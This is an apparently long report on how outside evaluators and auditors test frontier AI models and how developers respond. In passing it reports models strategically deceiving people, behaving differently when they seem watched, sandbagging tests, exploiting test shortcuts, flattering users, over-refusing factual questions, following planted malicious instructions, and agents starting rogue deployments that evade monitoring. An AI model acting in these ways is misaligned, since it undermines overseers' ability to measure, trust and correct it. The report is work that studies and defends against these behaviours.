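Unlike platforms under the Digital Services Act, frontier developers have mostly had no duty to respond publicly to outsiders who test their models. METR has published evaluations since March 2023, when it reported on GPT-4 and Claude, and government institutes, universities and other research groups have published hundreds more. Finding out whether a company fixed a particular fault usually means searching the company's own publications. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center made such a search on a large scale and found a specific public response to only about one in seven serious findings.

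### From agreement to publication

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same small group of organisations did the outside work for multiple developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models.

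In 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, to see how much it could contribute to AI research and development (R&D). A model that helps build its successors faster could leave people little time to notice new dangers. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and had 10 business days to query the model and see its reasoning (METR, 2026). It ran a few tests, including one in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report on it.

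Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed these terms, so readers know Anthropic could change the wording, but they can't tell what it changed. If Anthropic had misreported some of the 212 scores, ten days of querying would have given METR little chance of noticing.

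*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers also largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

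Outside tests have also often come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for a long time. Testing the model also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model is used.

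Companies usually see the results before the public does. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for one developer, including the UK and US government institutes. Evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

### 1,120 findings and 25 documented responses

In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which covers evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They narrowed the findings in stages:

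| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |

The researchers counted a finding as adverse only if it was empirical and described what could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Companies therefore cannot easily object that the researchers used someone else's definition of a hazard.

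A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%), the researchers found no response that met this test. They also documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

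Some well-known cases show that public knowledge of an evaluation depends heavily on what the company chooses to publish. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, then described the episode publicly and credited the government testers, which is the kind of response the definition requires.

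Apollo Research's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify. Apollo found that the model strategically deceived people and advised Anthropic not to release that version. In May 2025, Anthropic published this advice and reported that it had dealt with the underlying problem before releasing a later version. But Anthropic's own staff had also found related problems, so the fix may not have been a response to Apollo.

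METR (2026) reported in March that an outside tester had found several new weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its AI agents, and that Anthropic had since fixed some of them. Those fixes would not count if METR's report were the only public account of them, because the definition requires the company to document them itself.

The study therefore measures responses that outsiders can verify, and companies may have made many other repairs without announcing them. Let r be the share of serious findings that companies acted on, and a the share of those actions that they announced and credited to the evaluator. The researchers could observe only the product of the two:

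r × a = 25 / 179 ≈ 0.14

The companies acted on 28% of the findings if they announced half of their repairs, and on 70% if they announced one in five. Nobody outside the companies knows what share they announced. A company gains some goodwill by announcing a repair, but it also admits a fault and may help attackers looking for similar ones.

The sample could also make companies look worse than they are. If an evaluator reports a fault privately and the company fixes it at once, the finding may never be published, and so never counted. METR's 26-page report on Anthropic's monitoring went only to Anthropic and, in redacted form, to some of METR's staff. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the newest reports.

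The method could also make companies look more responsive than they are, because it counts a documented safeguard as a response whether or not anyone has checked that it works. Some faults also cannot be fully fixed after a model is released. In September 2025 the US centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so no later fix could reach the copies already downloaded.

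Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and Tlaie that calls for more outside access, and the study's recommendations are consistent with that paper. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and they recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes. The case for these procedures does not depend on the true value of r. In the earlier formula for repeated audits, the share of findings that a company fixed mattered more than adding a second team, and for frontier AI the public cannot tell whether that share is closer to 14% or 90%.

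### Faults that governments found

The best evidence that companies act on outside tests comes from government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* dates the institute's work to November 2023 and describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, the institute found several general ways around the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI reported fixing them. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on such safeguards that year. Some led to technical fixes and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules.

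Anthropic gave both governments' testers access to successive versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. It reported that one weakness they found was serious enough that it redesigned part of the system instead of patching it. The same testers could then check the new design in later rounds, which is a small example of what advocates of repeated auditing hope for.

These accounts come mostly from the companies, which are more likely to publicise the repairs they made than the advice they ignored. They also concern faults, such as ways past a filter, that testers can demonstrate exactly and engineers can often fix in days without delaying a launch. These cases don't show what a company would do if a government tester concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

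### When two rivals tested each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and published the results together in August. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than its own models did, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. Nearly every model from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs.

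OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which made false answers rare but also made the models less useful. OpenAI's own models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

A rival has the skill to test a frontier model, has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and doesn't need to be paid. But when two companies test each other, both have something to lose from a harsh report. Each company also used tests it had developed on its own models, and these may have been unfair to the other company's models.

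In its account, OpenAI cited progress in GPT-5 on flattery, factual errors and misuse. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August and must have done most of the work on it before the exchange, so this progress is poor evidence that the exchange changed anything.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Most of these tests looked at a single model, but METR has also tried to assess whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

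METR organised the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to start one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

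METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Other terms favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving its information for publication, and readers would not have known. Charnock and colleagues warn that an exit clause lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public even when people know a review took place. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that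 were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

This candour helps readers judge the report, but it also shows that independence depends on more than payment. Gujarat's factories could influence auditors by choosing whom to hire, and a frontier developer can influence even an unpaid evaluator by deciding whether to give it access again. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

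### What METR disputed in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports combine internal and external work more directly. Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk, and METR examines whether the evidence supports the argument. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models autonomously contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, internal material, written answers and interviews, and also published a review by its own staff. METR thought the methods it used at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

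The reviews have influenced the text of the reports. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 11 and March 3, 2026, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second.

The sharpest disagreement was over a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work involved.

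METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the public version, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. Although the outside check had led to corrections, the second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

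METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes to the text but none to their conclusions.

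METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the changes since the previous report.

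The dispute was partly about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without an outsider who could compare the two versions, the public would not have known how close to two Anthropic's estimate was.

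### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

That review accompanied METR's second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR interviewed staff and studied internal training data and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that METR did not request or receive access to try those models.

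Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that figure subjective.

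Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

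Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But it also means that evaluators can publish less of what they find as they learn more about this subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version from Anthropic. He also quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

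By then METR had started to get broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results.

### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on the most powerful AI systems think outside evaluation does harm. They argue that a company can currently build and release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and that evaluators who accept this place the burden of proof on the public, which has less money and much less information than the company. Outside testing may also reassure people, even though the UK institute does not certify any model as safe and METR has said that it does not claim to provide meaningful oversight. These campaigners would rather put the effort into passing laws.

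Defenders of evaluation reply that the law, not the evaluators, put the burden of proof on a product's opponents. Where no rule forbids a product, opponents must persuade legislators to make one, and evidence from tests can help. A new law is also easier to enforce if people already know how to do the testing. American drug makers could once sell almost anything. Congress required them to submit evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962, after disasters had shown the need.

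The Belfer Center counted one binding action among 211 adverse findings, which so far gives this reply limited support. The count may miss laws that respond to evaluations in general, since it tracks the outcomes of particular findings. Companies have made larger changes after accidents. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

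Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, agrees with part of the objection. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for an outsider to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to companies.

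When METR reviewed the February risk report, it found the company's case inadequate but thought the models safe enough, and its finding could not delay anything. A drug regulator that found a manufacturer's evidence inadequate could refuse approval until the manufacturer supplied more. But there are accepted ways to test a drug, while Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If developers had to prove that it would not, they might be unable to do so for any sufficiently capable model, and the rule would then amount to the ban the critics want.

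## Frontier AI: have testing methods and reports become standard?

Outside testing of frontier models began with one-off exercises, such as METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. Companies, evaluators and governments have since written several guides to testing and reporting. Their recommendations for what a report should include are increasingly similar, but all the guides are voluntary and none sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

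### Five guides in a year

An early industry report, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, use outside assessors. To check a company's claim that its model cannot help build a biological weapon, an assessor might rerun the company's own test, attack the safeguards with different methods, or provide expertise the company lacks, such as in virology. The report does not require members to follow any of these practices. It acknowledges that assessors' results were hard to compare because technical standards did not yet exist.

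The following month, the Frontier Model Forum tried to influence an official standard for testing AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and pointed to the forum's own reports as a record of suitable practices. Working methods can become a standard in this way, but here the companies being tested also described the methods.

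*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025, is a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer should publish an example question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and human experts' scores. It should also state what result would have changed its conclusion. STREAM is a standard for reports, so a company could meet every item and still release a dangerous model.

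In December 2025, evaluators wrote their own standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, it was published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, founded and chairs. Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and the company under test must not control them through money or management. Evaluators fill in a checklist, as METR did for its 2026 report on four companies and its later assessment of Anthropic's research.

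*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites AEF-1 with authors from Transluce, METR and AVERI who also co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues. The field is small, so ideas spread quickly, but evaluators are also largely writing the rules for their own independence.

Governments took longer to publish a joint guide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government AI institutes, began under another name in November 2024. Its ten members include the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026 and advises outside evaluators on tests that a computer can grade. For example, it advises them to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark,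 and to compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

The network's guide shows how one institute's methods can spread to others. NIST (2026) reports that members reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 that reflected much of the US institute's own work, including a draft guide to benchmark testing. The network's guide built on that draft. It doesn't cover AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. The members' first common guide therefore includes some of the easiest tests to standardise but omits many of those most relevant to catastrophic risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the network's further work.

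Joint testing may also spread the leading institutes' methods without giving other members the means to check those methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents. Kenya gained access to the models through the exercise, but there is no public record of how long that access would last. The paper recommends that each participant lead at least one area of testing and receive model access and computing power directly.

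The fifth guide, published in May, came from OpenAI, whose models outsiders test. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, what they tested, how much time and computing power they allowed, and how they looked for misleading results. For agents, it also asks them to describe the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. When evaluators measure the abilities of OpenAI's models, the company asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent.

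METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows why these details matter. METR measures how long tasks take humans, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding these reduced the estimate to about six hours.

The guides overlap on the basics of reporting. STREAM and OpenAI both ask for details of the tested model and its safeguards. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's government institute asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its method. But UK AISI, the British institute, listed unresolved questions from the network's discussions, including what evaluators should keep secret and how flexible a report template should be.

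### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 has already drawn criticism. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1 itself.

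The AEF-1 checklist's question about evaluation staff's employment covers only current jobs at the company or a direct competitor, not jobs they recently left or might soon take. METR could therefore answer "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

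AEF-1 also forbids the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not forbid control by that company's competitors. The evaluator only has to disclose any ownership stakes they hold. This could matter for the AI research firm Goodfire, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

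The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter, is stricter on this point. It states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators who work inside them, which would cover competitors too. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. The evaluators have tightened at least one condition within a year, though only in a letter about one type of evaluation.

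### Four levels of assurance

Assessments that follow the same reporting rules can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference clear. Their own cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
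| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring |
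| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

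METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first level 1 audits. It resembled a level 2 audit in some respects, because METR had access to an unredacted draft and to staff. But level 2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves over months, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low, largely using information from Anthropic.

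The review could therefore catch a weak inference or an obvious gap in the evidence, but it could not rule out that Anthropic had withheld an important test result. A reader who knew only that an independent group had agreed with Anthropic might have trusted the conclusion too much, and a "level 1" label would have helped correct that.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published in November 2026, is harder to classify. It took months and drew on internal data, as a level 2 audit might. But METR did not query the unreleased models it studied, which even a level 1 auditor normally does. A single label can hide such differences, so readers also need to know what the auditors could see and do.

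### How company reports scored

STREAM provides a way to measure how similar companies' reports are. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. Most of the tests in them were scored by two analysts working separately, and the whole group then settled disagreements. The companies could then comment on the scores.

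Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no single report came close to meeting all 16. On each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have proved the conclusion wrong.

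McCaslin led the work on STREAM, so the scorers were not neutral about its value. However, one of their examples shows that missing details can change what a result means. All three reports used versions of a test in which the model troubleshoots virology experiments. In OpenAI's version, the model picked one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on the harder version they recommend, which requires finding every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill that the easier version had not shown.

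The three reports were published before STREAM, so their scores are a baseline for measuring convergence. Scoring newer reports from the same companies against the same criteria would show whether practice has changed. But a higher score might come from copying competitors or responding to regulators, and would not show that the models were safer.

### Whether the results supported the conclusions

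Critics of the 2025 reports made a more serious complaint, that companies published test results without explaining why those results meant their models were safe. OpenAI judged o3 to be close to but below its high-risk threshold for biology. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI did not state what score would have put the model over the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area but gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder version of one test.

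Critics also suspected that companies were underestimating their models' abilities by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at AI research tasks and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, as a real user could make, and got about 0.72.

These criticisms do not show that the models were dangerous. A model can answer questions about viruses better than an expert and still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. But a company that relies on this distinction needs to explain it and say what evidence would change its conclusion.

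Some newer reports do more to explain their conclusions. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports set out arguments connecting the evidence to the conclusions, so METR could dispute specific points. This is progress, at least at one company, but METR did not find every argument convincing, and outsiders still cannot check much of the evidence.

### How company safety policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines policies instead of test reports. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and control catastrophic risks. These frameworks spread quickly, with twelve companies publishing one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The paper scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

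Of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice from any framework on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between this combined score and the median was largest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. For analysing and evaluating risk, the combined score was only 28%, so companies had few good examples to follow.

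The researchers are from SaferAI, an organisation that promotes AI risk management, and one of them had led development of the scheme on which the criteria are based. A low score may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what a framework should include. The scores also measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Still, the study found that most companies used vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Such wording would make any framework hard to audit, because an auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to consider something.

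Stelling and colleagues found that when companies revised their frameworks, some commitments became weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Several companies also measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. If one company accepted more risk, others could do the same and still meet their own policies. Companies' practices might then converge on a lower standard, which would look like success if judged only by similarity.

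### Why a test stops working

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic fields. In the paper that introduced the benchmark in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The scores are not strictly comparable because the newer model could use tools, but in under two years a leading model became able to answer most of the questions on a test that every model had failed.

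Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. On a 200-question test, models that score 97% and 98% differ by two answers, which may be due to chance. Tests of dangerous knowledge can lose their value even earlier. A model that does much worse than experts probably lacks some of the knowledge it would need to cause harm. Once a model does better than experts, its score no longer supports that conclusion, and a higher score reveals little about what the model could help someone do.

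Old test questions can also end up in training data, as Manheim and colleagues warned. An agent with web access may find the answers during the test.

A test can also become outdated because the testers allowed too little computing power. OpenAI cites an experiment by the UK institute in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the higher limit, so the experiment did not show the most the models could do. As computing power gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford larger budgets than the standard was based on.

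The hardest problem is that a model's responses can change with the person or situation it appears to be dealing with. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but when the person appeared to be an AI company's employee, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the effect harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

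In another experiment, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly. The model was led to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, but it still answered correctly. However, in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in the comparison condition, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether its aims matched what its developers wanted. This suspicion may be why it answered correctly.

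### Keeping the procedure and changing the questions

One response is to standardise the procedure but replace the questions, as an examination board writes a new paper each year for the same syllabus. An AI standard could specify how evaluators choose tasks, grade answers and report computing budgets. NAAIMES similarly recommends using the same grading criteria for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out the most each model can do. Evaluators who adjust prompts along the way should record each change and its effect.

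New questions make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose last year's model scored 80% on the old test and this year's scores 70% on a new one. The newer model appears to be worse, but if last year's model scores 50% on the new test, the newer model is 20 points better. When METR added tasks to its measurements and changed its testing software, it disclosed the changes and retested models under the new setup. Other evaluators could do the same, as long as developers keep old models available to them.

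Keeping the new questions secret makes it harder for companies to train models on them, but it also prevents readers from judging whether the questions are good. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Secrecy also does little to stop models from recognising a test by its general style.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that reviewing random conversations would be enough, because it does not let evaluators anticipate new problems. An audit standard could require evaluators to use both methods and explain any differences between the results, since neither replaces the other.

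The procedure also needs revision, though less often than the questions. The first version of STREAM, which was meant to be updated, covers benchmark tests but not attempts to break safeguards or experiments on whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Within a year of its publication, OpenAI was recommending that reports on agents describe the harness and the number of retries, details that mattered much less when most tests consisted of questions and answers.

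## Internal audit teams and embedded evaluators at AI companies

A company can follow every rule in a reporting guide and still omit a failed test from its report, or leave a safeguard switched off where nobody tested it. To find such gaps, a checker needs to see the company's records and question its staff. Internal auditors would have this access and would report to the board. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in the company's offices, would have some of this access and could publish what they found.

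### What internal auditors would do

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2024 that frontier developers need internal audit teams. Such a team could find weaknesses in risk management and inform the board more accurately than managers might. According to Gomez and colleagues' summary, Schuett also saw three difficulties: audits can slow releases, auditors need rare technical skills, and auditors find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company still led by its founders.

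Gomez and colleagues describe how an internal audit team could operate. Its head, the chief audit executive, ranks the company's risks and proposes an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months. The board approves the plan, which makes it harder for managers to steer auditors away from weaknesses.

In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. That may be often enough for governance, because the person with authority to stop a release usually keeps that authority when the model changes. But findings about a model become outdated much sooner, partly because frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. A developer could release three newer models before the next annual audit. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases.

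The plan can also become outdated. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people who used its model for cyberattacks were still directing the operations themselves. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Auditors following a plan from that summer might have spent too little time on this risk.

Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits of governance and stable systems, extra audits for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident, and software that checks some controls continuously. They do not recommend auditing everything more often, because every interview and document request takes safety staff away from their own work.

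Staffing internal audits involves a similar compromise. Employees can examine confidential information without it leaving the company, while an outside firm has more credibility and auditing experience. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular audits. A company can also change who does the work as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

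Developers could recruit auditors from their own safety teams, but those recruits would need to wait before auditing controls they had helped design. Covering all the necessary skills may be harder. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit the work of a role it lacks. A small permanent team could hardly do this without outside specialists.

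Those specialists do not need to see the most sensitive evidence. The chief audit executive could examine it alone and answer their questions about it. This would protect secrets, but the specialists would have to trust the answers.

### From the audit plan to the board

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a lapse that an internal audit might have caught. Contractors had held 133 million conversations with the company's models without the usual protection against biological misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

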